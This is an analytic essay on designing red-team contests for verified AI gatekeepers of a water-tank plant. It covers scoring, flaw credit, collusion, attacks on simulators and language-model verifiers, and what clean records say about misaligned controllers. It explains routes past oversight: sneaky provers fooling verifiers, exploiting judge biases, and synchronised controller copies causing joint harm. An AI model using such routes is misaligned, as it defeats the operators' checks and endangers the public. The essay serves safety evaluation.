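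Rounding can also put a run on the wrong side of a limit. In one task at ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that test and verify control systems, a car's throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe failures that one tool found with angles just under this limit. The results file rounded some of the angles to exactly 61.2, so the independent checker rejected those failures. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both the tool's team and the checker were right.

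A gatekeeper contest can avoid that dispute by accepting inputs at full precision. If the tank reaches 4.0000001 m, the referee could follow the rule Ladner and colleagues describe for borderline counterexamples, and credit the red team without penalising the blue team.

Harm outside the approved assumptions, such as a flood on a night when demand falls to 0.01 m, needs a separate budget, or red teams will stop looking for it. The Ethereum Foundation did something similar in its contest on Fusaka, an upgrade to its blockchain. Only code specific to the upgrade was in scope, and the foundation directed reports of other flaws to its bug bounty programme. Many errors in a world model would fall under the separate budget, because a blue team usually declares the ranges in its model as assumptions.

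### Why refusals must cost something

Suppose the referee tests three gatekeepers on 100 benign controllers and 400 malicious ones. Gatekeeper A accepts 92 benign controllers and one malicious controller, which floods the tank. B accepts 40 benign controllers and no malicious ones, and C refuses everything. The table ranks them under four illustrative scoring rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
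|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the breaches | 1 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie, then A |
| Share of benign controllers accepted, doubled if there is no breach | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 10 points per benign controller accepted, minus 150 per breach | 770 | 400 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Fewest breaches, then most benign controllers accepted | 1 breach, 92 accepted | 0 breaches, 40 accepted | 0 breaches, 0 accepted | B, C, A |

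Counting breaches gives no value to usefulness. C's designers tie for first place with a gatekeeper that nobody could use.

The doubling rule is a simplified version of the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula. Under this rule, A's breach lowers its score as much as rejecting 46 more benign controllers would, because an unbreached gatekeeper that accepted only 46 would also score 0.92. But breaches after the first don't lower the score any further, so a gatekeeper that accepted all 500 controllers would score 1.00 and win.

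The third rule uses VNN-COMP's numbers, so a gatekeeper gains 10 points for each benign controller it accepts and loses 150 for each breach. The gatekeeper that accepted everything would score −59,000. A accepts 52 more benign controllers than B, which is worth 520 points, so A falls behind B if the penalty for a breach is more than 520. The winner therefore depends on the penalty the organisers choose, and also on the size of the test set. With 200 benign controllers and the same acceptance rates, A would stay ahead until the penalty passed 1,040.

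Under the same rule, if a red team submitted ten copies of the controller that beat A, A would lose 1,500 points and finish last, although it still has only one flaw. The organisers should deduct points for each distinct flaw rather than for each controller.

If a contest ranks verifiers by breaches first, as the Lean Kernel Arena does with wrongly accepted proofs, no number of useful controllers can make up for a single breach, so even C ranks above A.

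Existing competitions differ in how heavily they penalize a failure. In SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers, a tool gains 2 points for correctly proving that a program is safe, loses 32 for a false claim of safety, and loses 16 for a false alarm. One false claim of safety therefore cancels 16 correct ones. Beyer gives these figures for 2024 in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, and SV-COMP still used them in 2026.

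In 2005, SMT-COMP deducted as many points for the worst kind of error as it awarded for eight correct answers. It now ranks solvers in each division by fewest errors and uses the number of problems solved only to break ties. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition is stricter. One wrong answer in a category removes a solver from that category's ranking, according to results published by the French laboratory CRIL.

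SMT-COMP also has an overall ranking with a fixed penalty for errors. In each division, a solver without errors scores the square of the fraction of problems it solved, and a solver with any errors scores −2. The organisers then weight the divisions by size. If a solver can solve every problem but has a probability p of containing a bug, its expected score is (1 − p) − 2p, so entering is worthwhile if p is below one third. The organisers wanted a penalty that rewarded reliability without discouraging new solvers. As with the doubling rule, further errors in the same division add no penalty.

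The right penalty for a breach depends on what the blue team claims about its gatekeeper. If the team claims that no controller can flood the tank, one breach refutes the claim, so ranking by breaches first is fair. The organisers would still need a minimum acceptance rate. A minimum of 30% would exclude C and leave B ahead of A.

A points rule is better for comparing gatekeepers that allow for occasional failure. The organisers could base the penalty on the plant. If a flood costs the town £600,000 and each benign controller saves it £10,000, a breach should cancel the points earned by accepting 60 benign controllers, and B wins. But this treats each malicious controller in the test as if it had been submitted to the real waterworks, and nobody knows how often that would happen. The organisers should therefore publish the number of breaches and the acceptance rate alongside any combined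 score.

### What a red team's find is worth

The closest model for paying red teams is the audit contest, in which anyone can look for flaws in a blockchain program and share a prize. These contests weight findings by severity, but the weights vary. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives a high-severity finding 10 shares and a medium one 3. The ratio is 5 to 1 in CodeHawks' *What is a finding?* and 2 to 1 in Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, which covers a contest for AI agents. DARPA scored submissions in the AI Cyber Challenge by how much work they saved a developer, so a repair was worth more than a proof that the flaw existed.

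Organisers can often measure harm to a plant directly. If the tank's floor area is 100 m², overfilling it by 1 cm spills 1 m³ of water and overfilling it by 50 cm spills 50 m³. A spill of less than 10 m³ or a worn-out valve could, for example, earn 3 points, and a larger spill could earn 10. All runs should last the same time, since a controller that spilled 1 m³ a day could otherwise earn 10 points just by running longer.

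The referee should not lower a breach's score because it depends on unlikely conditions, since a malicious controller can behave well until those conditions occur. Suppose an attack works only after 18 steps in a row with demand in the lower half of its range, and each step is equally likely to fall in either half. The chance that any particular 18 steps will meet this condition is 1 in 262,144, but with one-minute steps the controller would wait only about a year on average. The referee should publish this waiting time with the score.

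The price shouldn't depend on which part of the gatekeeper failed either. Paying more for verifier faults would draw red teams away from specifications, where mistakes seem to be common. There is still a case for doing so, because a proof checker that accepts a proof of False will accept anything. If the organisers want teams to examine every part, they could add a bonus for the first breach in each. Code4rena similarly reserves 10% of its main prize pool as a bonus for whoever finds the largest number of unique serious flaws.

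An attack that works on several gatekeepers matters more than one that exploits a single team's typing error. But if five blue teams use the same public proof checker, one fault in it could breach all five, and awarding full points for each breach would give red teams little reason to attack unusual designs. A compromise would be to award, for example, 10 points for the flaw and 2 for each additional gatekeeper it defeats.

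Organisers should record effort but not reward it. A plant's owner should worry more about a flaw that cost $50 to find than one that cost $50,000, so rewarding effort would give the larger prize to the less worrying flaw. Teams could also exaggerate their hours. The AI Cyber Challenge gave every finalist the same budget, but Zhang and colleagues report that no team used all of its computing or language-model allowance. Ranking the teams by language-model spending gives the same order as the final scores, except that two teams are swapped. If organisers reported breaches without the red team's spending, a gatekeeper could therefore look strong just because its attackers spent little.

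### When several teams find the same flaw

CodeHawks treats two findings as duplicates if they have the same root cause, even if teams rate their severity differently. A practical test for gatekeepers is whether one repair stops both attacks. The repaired gatekeeper must still accept the benign controllers, because one that refused everything would stop every attack and make unrelated flaws look like duplicates.

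The test can't settle every case. The AI Cyber Challenge organisers planted five memory errors in one long function and counted them separately. Several teams' software merged them because the crashes looked similar, while other teams wrote a single patch that fixed all five. Organisers would need to say in advance how large a single repair can be. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, notes that DARPA also penalised teams for submitting several patches for the same root cause.

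Code4rena divides the credit with a formula. If n people report a high-severity flaw, each gets

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

shares. One finder gets 10, two get 4.25 each and three get about 2.41 each. The total shrinks as n grows, which is meant to stop people from submitting the same flaw under several names. In one of the platform's worked examples, the only finder of a serious flaw receives about $4,799, while a full share of a flaw with 19 reports is worth about $17. Judges can award only part of a share to someone who found the flaw but missed its worst consequence. The best report earns a 30% bonus, which would be useful in a gatekeeper contest because the referee has to understand each attack.

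The formula doesn't always prevent cheating. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) analyses the version with 0.9 in place of 0.85. Two honest finders get 4.5 shares each. If one of them submits the flaw twice, each of the three reports earns 2.7 shares, so the cheat gets 5.4 instead of 4.5.

HackenProof's *CA bounty distribution rules* use the same formula and promise that submitting a flaw from several accounts doesn't earn more, but by this arithmetic it can. With 0.85, the cheat still collects about 4.8 shares instead of 4.25. Only a sole finder loses by submitting twice.

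The organisers would have to lower the factor to 0.5 to make a second copy unprofitable regardless of how many rivals have found the flaw. Two honest finders would then get only 2.5 shares each. Checking teams' identities is a better solution, and it is practical with a few dozen entrants. The referee should also reveal how many teams found a flaw only after the match ends, because a cheat who knows that others have found it can safely add copies.

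### Who decides what failed

The referee can identify combined causes by repairing one suspected fault at a time and repeating the run. Suppose the blue team stops filling the tank 2 cm below the rim to allow for small errors. A coding error makes the verifier's predicted levels 1.5 cm too low, and a conversion error in the interface makes the readings another 1 cm too low. Together, the errors let the water reach 4.005 m, which is 0.5 cm above the rim. Repairing either error prevents the flood, so the referee should record one breach with two causes.

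If each error were 3 cm, repairing one would still leave the tank overflowing by 1 cm. The red team would then have found two flaws and should get full credit for both.

Neither team should decide whether a breach was the fault of the verifier or the specification. A blue team would rather blame the plant's owner for a weak specification than admit that its verifier is faulty. According to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, judges consider the views of the sponsor whose program is under attack, but they alone decide whether a finding is valid, how severe it is and whether it is a duplicate. SMT-COMP excludes organisers from rulings if they have ties to an entrant. That can leave few people to decide, since two of its three organisers in 2026 develop solvers.

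Price and colleagues ruled out expert judgement in the Cyber Grand Challenge because there would be too many submissions to score by hand. A gatekeeper contest should produce far fewer breaches, so people could examine each one. Paying the same prize for a breach of any part of the gatekeeper would also give the teams less to argue about.

### Hoarding, collusion and flooding

A red team that finds two flaws may submit one and save the other for the next match. This makes sense if each match has a single prize for the top team, because a team that is already winning gains nothing from a second flaw. Paying for every flaw removes most of the incentive to hold one back.

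DARPA's time penalty also reduced the score for flaws submitted later in a round. Under the formula in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a report on another finalist's system, a flaw submitted halfway through earned 75% of its full value.

Between matches, the referee could run each successful controller against the previous version of the gatekeeper. A flaw that was already in that version could earn, for example, half the usual points. Awarding no points would be unfair to a team that had honestly missed the flaw the first time.

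Flaws in software that real systems already use are more urgent. Code4rena has special rules to encourage prompt reporting of critical flaws in live software, and lets sponsors fix them before the contest ends. A flaw in a public proof checker should get the same treatment.

Collusion between red and blue teams is harder to prevent. Suppose a breach earns the red team R pounds and costs the blue team L pounds in prize money. If R is larger than L, the blue team can plant a flaw, tell a friendly red team where it is and share the profit. If L is larger than R, the blue team can pay a red team that finds a flaw to keep quiet.

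Setting R equal to L would remove both profits, but the equality is easily broken, for example when several red teams share the credit. Under the doubling rule, a gatekeeper that has been breached once loses nothing from a second breach, so its blue team could sell further flaws without penalty. Having several independent red teams makes silence expensive to buy, because the blue team would have to pay every team that might find the flaw. The organisers' own malicious controllers also help, since nobody can pay to have them withheld.

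To discourage flooding, CodeHawks disqualifies anyone whose findings are more than 85% invalid. A contestant with six invalid findings and one valid one would be disqualified, but a second valid finding would prevent that. This rule is harsher than DARPA's gradual penalty and easier to trigger by accident. CodeHawks also bans submissions that rely mainly on AI, because it found most of them poor. A gatekeeper contest doesn't need this ban because the referee can run each controller to see whether it causes harm.

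### Attacks on the referee's simulator

Once the organisers publish the referee's simulation, red teams can exploit its errors instead of the gatekeeper's. Contestants do study the models used to score them. At ARCH-COMP 2026, for example, the team behind the tool ATheNA reverse-engineered each model to decide which inputs to favour, according to Khandait and colleagues. That is legitimate when the aim is to make the model fail. But if a simulated tank gains water whenever the inflow changes twice in one step, a controller could flood it under any gatekeeper, and the result would not be evidence about real tanks.

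The referee can catch many of these cases by repeating each breach with small changes that the blue team's assumptions allow, such as a starting level a few millimetres higher. SMT-COMP similarly scrambles its problems slightly so that solvers can't recognise them by surface features. Some real faults would fail this test, because an attack may depend on one exact value. For those, the organisers could have a different team build a second simulation, keep it secret, and let the red team adapt its attack to it under supervision. ARCH-COMP publishes both the failures that each tool reported and the number that its checker confirmed. A gatekeeper contest could do the same for each red team, showing how many of its breaches appeared in only one simulation.

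## What does a contest without a breach show?

Suppose the match ends and none of the red teams' 400 malicious controllers has flooded the tank. Until somebody shows how good the attackers were, this result is little evidence that the gatekeeper works, because a weak red team would also have failed against a faulty one.

### The rule of three

Statistics offers a simple answer, but only under strict conditions. Suppose the organisers drew the 400 controllers at random from a fixed population, such as the output of a program that generates malicious controllers, and a fraction p of that population would breach the gatekeeper. Each controller then fails to breach it with probability 1 − p, and all 400 fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

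(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 400 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 400p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/400, or 0.75% (the exact answer is 0.746%). For n controllers the bound is 3/n, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

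A surgeon's next hundred patients will probably resemble the last hundred, but a red team's controllers aren't a random sample, and they aren't independent of each other. If eight teams each submit 50 variations on one idea, the contest is closer to eight trials than 400, and the upper bound for eight trials is 31%. The teams also learn from their failures, so the 401st controller may be much more dangerous than the first.

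Even a valid bound of 0.75% would not be very reassuring. With a true breach rate of 0.5%, there is a 13% chance that 400 controllers would all fail. An attacker who then tried 1,000 more from the same population on a private copy of the gatekeeper would have a 99% chance of finding one that worked, and could use it every time.

The rule does apply when the referee runs a single controller many times to test a probabilistic claim, because new random numbers make the runs independent. After 300 runs without a failure, the referee could say with 95% confidence that this controller fails at most 1% of the time, which was Safe-visor's limit for the heated room. Each new controller would need its own 300 runs.

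### Very rare failures

Testing can't establish much about very rare failures even when nobody is trying to cause them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems on civil airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. They asked what an observer should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure, having known nothing about its failure rate beforehand. In their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

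t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this formula, a tank that has gone a year without a flood has a 50% chance of going another year without one, and about a 9% chance of going another ten. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with good reasons to trust the program. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

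This analysis assumes that the test resembles ordinary use, but a malicious controller does not behave like an ordinary user. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users could tolerate such a fault, but an attacker who knew about it might be able to trigger it on the first day.

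A proof can be one reason to trust a program in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that methods for removing faults or proving their absence are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. They complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A long series of gatekeeper contests could supply some of those figures. They also noted that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, so whether the test equipment could be trusted had become a bigger source of doubt. In a gatekeeper contest, that equipment is the referee's simulation.

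### Schneier's case against cracking contests

In the 1990s, companies often offered a prize to anyone who could break their security product, then advertised that nobody had. In his cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) called such contests a terrible way to demonstrate security, for three reasons.

Bruce Schneier thought the rules of cipher-breaking contests were usually unfair. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to read it. Nobody won, yet cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed. The contestants had only the encrypted file, whereas a cryptanalyst normally knows the whole algorithm and can report a weakness that falls short of a complete break.

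Giving red teams full access to the gatekeeper removes most of this objection. But the organisers still decide what counts as a breach, so a team could find a real weakness and earn no points for it. Giving some credit for harmless runs that contradict the gatekeeper's predictions would help. Schneier went further in a contest for his own cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of any kind.

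Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all try the same thing, or none of them may be competent. Publishing the attempts largely answers this objection. ARIA requires its red team to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and Ammann wants the reports to serve as a credible external record of how well each system withstood attack. If the record for the tank showed that nobody had tried to forge a sensor's time stamp, the red teams could start with that attack in the next round.

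Schneier's last objection, in 1998, was that prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of a competent analyst's time, and the analyst might get nothing. He thought even $100,000 was too little for a thorough job. A guaranteed fee removes the risk of working for nothing but can still be too small. ARIA's red team has a budget of £2–3 million. If it attacks five systems in each of seven sprints, the most that the call expected it to handle at once, that comes to about £57,000–86,000 per attack, which is close to the sum Schneier thought inadequate. The fee may still be enough, because AI tools let an attacker do far more in an hour than was possible in 1998.

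Part of Schneier's argument applies even to a well-run contest. He imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house. If nobody claimed the prize, a burglar might have got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. A red team that finds a fault in a popular proof checker could likewise keep quiet and sell it elsewhere. Contracts and identity checks make this less likely but can't rule it out.

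Schneier concluded that people should trust a system based on how much analysis it has had, not on whether it survived a contest. The same is true of a gatekeeper. A contest can pay for the analysis and record it, but without that record, the absence of a breach deserves very little weight.

### DARPA's HACMS programme

The best evidence that verified systems can withstand a serious attack comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how blue teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Draper Laboratory led the red team, and the security company AIS did most of the attacking.

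The original vehicles were easy to break into. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team crashed the quadcopter operator's computer and then took over the quadcopter in flight, and that it broke into the Little Bird within an hour.

The blue team then proved three things about the quadcopter's new software. It is memory-safe, which rules out many common attacks. It discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. And every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect. The mission computers on both aircraft also switched to seL4, which is proved to keep programs in different partitions separate. But the Little Bird's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

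After each of the first two phases, the red team had six weeks to attack, with all the design documents and source code. In the second phase it also received administrator rights in the partition that ran Linux and the camera software. This made the test more like a gatekeeper match, because the attackers could run any program inside the vehicle. They wrecked the camera software but couldn't break out of the partition or disturb the flight, even when they attacked the quadcopter in the air. They also failed to break in from outside. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, adds that the team repeated the attack on the Little Bird with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

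A later demonstration came closer still to testing a malicious controller. Attackers put malware in the Little Bird's camera software, as a dishonest supplier might, and used it to try to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the attack failed too.

In August 2021, DARPA invited everyone at the hacking convention DEF CON to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine. This was the sort of open challenge that Schneier criticised. Without a record of how many people tried and for how long, the result adds little to the six-week tests.

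DARPA's case study claims that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the programme's "revolutionary advances" but states that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft violated its geofence, the virtual boundary that its software was supposed to enforce, because the specification did not match what people wanted. The team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly. Some users believed that the verification tools provided stronger guarantees than they did.

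The two accounts can be reconciled. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final assessment, which found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it examined in the last phase. The proofs seem to have held, while a specification and a vehicle model failed. In a gatekeeper contest, both the geofence violation and the crash would count as breaches, so HACMS would not have been free of breaches.

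DARPA also excluded physical access from the tests and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Radio jamming could still cut off an aircraft from its operator, and an attacker who stole an authorised operator's identity could give the aircraft any command. The programme excluded much of communications security too, and the red team found weaknesses there.

### Planting flaws to measure the red team

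Organisers can measure how well a red team finds flaws by secretly planting some. Suppose they plant 20 flaws in various versions of a gatekeeper and the team finds 16. The team then has an estimated 80% chance of finding another flaw of the same kind. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 94%.

This estimate makes it possible to say what a clean record is worth. Suppose that, before the match, an independent expert thought the real gatekeeper was equally likely to have one such flaw or none. A clean record can come about in two ways:

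- The flaw exists and the team misses it, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
- There is no flaw to find, with probability 0.5.

After a clean record, the chance of a hidden flaw therefore falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the chance would be about 31% and 5%.

If the team had found only 5 of the 20 planted flaws, the chance of a hidden flaw would have fallen only to 43%. The finalists in the Cyber Grand Challenge had a similar success rate, proving 20 of the 82 flawed services vulnerable, so a service that survived the 2016 final was hardly more trustworthy than before.

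The overall share of planted flaws that a team finds can hide its weaknesses. Suppose the organisers planted 20 flaws, and the team found all ten in the verifier, four of the five in the interface and two of the five in the specification. It found 80% overall, but only 40% of the specification flaws. If this team then found no breach, that would be good evidence about the verifier but poor evidence about the specification, which is where HACMS had some of its remaining problems. Five flaws are too few for a reliable percentage, so the organisers would need to plant more of each kind.

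The bigger difficulty is making planted flaws resemble real ones. Organisers can plant only flaws they can think of, and the most important flaws may be ones nobody has thought of. They could reintroduce bugs that developers have already fixed, such as the Lean kernel bugs of July 2026, but a well-prepared red team would recognise them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA hid its flaws in real projects totalling 54 million lines of code, so at least the surrounding code was realistic.

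Planting flaws in a gatekeeper raises two further problems. A red team with full access could find the flaw immediately by comparing the altered version with the original, so each team should receive only one version. If the blue team has proved its code correct, a planted error will usually break the proof, which the red team would discover by rechecking the proof. Planted flaws therefore work best in the parts that no proof covers, such as the specification, the world model and much of the interface.

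Mistakes in other people's software can sometimes take the place of planted flaws. Fisher and colleagues describe how the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine code, by feeding them random programs. By 2011 he had reported 325 bugs in various compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but they were in a part the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. His group found no errors in CompCert's verified core after about six years of processor time. The same tool had found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler it tested, so the group knew it could find such errors.

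### Effort, computing power and the date

The CompCert result also included a measure of the effort spent on testing. Organisers who report no breach in a gatekeeper contest should likewise state how many hours the attackers spent, how much computing they used and which AI models they had. If the red team is automated, the organisers can also repeat the attack with different budgets.

For example, the team might find 6 of the 20 planted flaws with $1,000 of computing, 11 with $10,000 and 16 with $100,000. The team finds five more flaws with each tenfold increase in spending, so an attacker with $1 million might breach a verifier that went unbreached at $100,000. If the team had instead found 15, 16 and 16 flaws at those budgets, spending more on the same methods would probably reveal few others, although a different method might reveal more.

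Many flaws may remain even when the curve is flat, because the easiest ones to find usually turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system, whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that remain after a long search tend to be ones that rarely cause failures, but a malicious controller may be able to trigger them deliberately.

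Attackers also improve between contests. In her call for proposals, Ammann cites two examples from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, its developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, and had survived the long public scrutiny that Schneier recommended.

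A contest without a breach in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an attack in late 2026, and organisers should publish the date of every result. Because the blue team froze its gatekeeper before the match, a later red team can attack the same version with newer models. ARIA's sprints don't automatically include these repeat attacks, since each blue team agrees on a new target every eight weeks. A system that survived the first sprint in autumn 2026 could go more than a year without another official attack before the programme ends in November 2027.

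The organisers could also give the newer red team a new set of planted flaws of similar difficulty. If it found 19 of 20 where the earlier team had found 16, it would be missing about 5% of such flaws instead of 20%. With the expert's starting estimate of 50%, a second contest without a breach would put the chance of a hidden flaw at about 5%, counting only the newer team's result. The organisers should not multiply the two teams' miss rates as if they were independent, because a flaw that one team missed is probably harder than average for the other to find.

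## What can the results show about misaligned controllers?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its operators want. Whether such a system would flood the tank despite a gatekeeper depends on three things:

- *Possibility* is whether any controller exists that the gatekeeper would accept and that would cause harm.
- *Ability* is whether the AI system could find such a controller.
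- *Propensity* is whether it would use one when nobody had asked it to.

A breach shows that a harmful controller can get past the verifier, because the controller exists and anyone can run it. If the red teams use AI systems and record what each one achieved and what resources it used, the contest also gives partial evidence about whether AI systems are able to build such controllers. It gives almost no evidence about whether they would do so without being told to, because the red teams are instructed to cause harm. An AI system that floods the tank on request might never do so while trying to save the town electricity.

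Suppose a match without a breach leaves a 17% chance of a hidden flaw, as in the earlier example, and the AI system in charge of the tank has a 50% chance of finding it. If the system would certainly use a flaw it found, the risk of a flood is 0.17 × 0.5 × 1, or 8.5%. If it would use the flaw with a probability of one in 1,000, the risk is 0.0085%. The contest helps to estimate the first two probabilities, but the risk still varies by a factor of 1,000 depending on how likely the system is to use the flaw.

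The town can avoid estimating propensity by assuming the worst about it, as AI control evaluations do, and trying to reduce the chance of a flaw to zero. If there is no flaw, it doesn't matter how able or willing the AI system is.

### Soundness against every prover

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier can ask questions before it decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition:

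- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, whichever prover it faces.

Here c and s are the permitted error rates, which must add up to less than 1. Completeness only has to hold for one honest prover, but soundness has to hold for all provers, however dishonest.

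Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention a classic example, Freivalds' check. The prover multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier tosses a coin for each column of C, which gives a list r of zeros and ones. It then checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

Suppose one entry in C is too large by 3. The check fails whenever the coin for that entry's column comes up 1, which happens half the time. If C has more errors, the check still fails at least half the time. The probability that a false C passes 20 checks, each with new coin flips, is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, while the 20 checks take about 60 million.

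A more intelligent prover does no better, because it must commit to C before the verifier tosses the coins. Greater intelligence also gives a controller no advantage against the tank's gatekeeper, which has an error rate of zero, so nobody needs to determine the controller's goals.

A controller's motives matter again when the harm falls outside the specification, as with the worn-out valve, or when the controller can break one of the gatekeeper's assumptions.

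Some proofs protect only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs of this kind and proofs that hold against unlimited provers. The second kind needs many more rounds of questions than the fastest proofs of the first kind. A blue team whose certificates assume a limited prover should say so, because its guarantee then depends partly on the ability of the controller's author.

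### Prover-verifier games

Interactive proofs normally use a hand-designed verifier. In a *prover-verifier game*, introduced in 2021, the verifier is a neural network that learns to check claims while the prover learns to make them.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover that resembles a red team. They used OpenAI language models and school maths problems, and prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it.

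The sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round before it could fool the verifier. The team also trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier. After the first round, none of them could fool a verifier 100 times smaller than the prover within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool a verifier 1,000 times smaller until the fourth round.

The contest was small, and its models are now long out of date. It tested ability rather than propensity, because the prompt told the prover to be sneaky. It also did not establish soundness in the usual sense, because Kirchner and colleagues defined soundness only against provers from the same family of models. They noted that there is no simple way to test a verifier against even all of those provers.

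Under idealised assumptions that real networks don't meet, the verifier is provably sound and complete when neither side of the game can gain by changing its strategy. Hammond and Adam-Day found that, in the 2021 version of the game, such a stable outcome no longer corresponds to a valid proof once the game's restrictions are relaxed. They also distinguish training a verifier to be right on average, as most machine learning does, from training it to keep its worst error small, which is what a gatekeeper needs.

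Training a prover to write checkable solutions can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and a second translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. A gatekeeper could similarly have one model design the best controller it can and another write the certificate.

The verifier's mistakes are harder to deal with. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that soundness doesn't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model, which may miss a flawed argument near the limit of its competence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that a fallible checker can still give a guarantee if someone can bound its errors. Suppose a reviewer passes a false claim at most 60% of the time in any one check, and fails a true one 2% of the time. A false claim then has at most a 4.7% chance of passing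 all six of six checks, and a true one has an 89% chance. With 20 checks, the false claim's chance drops to at most about 1 in 27,000, but the true claim's also falls, to 67%.

The 60% limit has to hold whatever the prover has said so far. Average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish such a limit, because language models that act as judges have systematic biases that a prover could exploit, such as a preference for longer answers. A gatekeeper contest against a language-model verifier can find such biases, but it can't show that none remain.

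### How a red team differs from a misaligned AI system

The concern about misalignment applies to the larger system behind the controller, because a small network that turns water levels into inflows has no motives. That system might be a frontier model that writes controllers or, as Dalrymple originally proposed, one that someone has turned into a controller by fine-tuning or compressing it.

A red team using the best models it can get is probably better at finding flaws than one of those models alone, because the team adds human expertise and can pay for more computing. The results may therefore overstate the ability of a misaligned system of the same generation, though they will understate that of a later one.

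Red teams also know a great deal about the gatekeeper, because the organisers give them its code and proofs. A controller in service may see only its sensor readings and which of its requests the gatekeeper refused, but it could learn things that no red team knows, such as which nights the repair crew usually shuts the main. If the same model helped to write the specification, it could also have left something out on purpose. A contest with separate red and blue teams doesn't test this, but the organisers could let a red team draft part of the specification and see whether the blue team notices what is missing.

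A match may last a week, while a controller could run for years in thousands of plants. This difference matters a lot for guarantees that allow occasional failure. Safe-visor permits a 1% chance of failure in six hours, so 1,000 heated rooms could have about ten failures every six hours, or 40 a day, even if the guarantee held for each room. The difference doesn't affect the tank's guarantee, because the red team can choose the sequence of demands that a controller would otherwise have to wait for.

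Copies of one controller can also do harm together that none could do alone. Suppose that 100 tanks, each with a floor area of 100 m², share a supply main that can deliver 600 m³ a minute. A request to raise the water level by 0.10 m takes 10 m³, which is safe for any single tank. If all 100 controllers make that request in the same minute, the requests total 1,000 m³ and the pressure collapses across the town, even though each gatekeeper checked its own tank correctly. The copies don't need to communicate, because identical programs with synchronised clocks will act at the same time.

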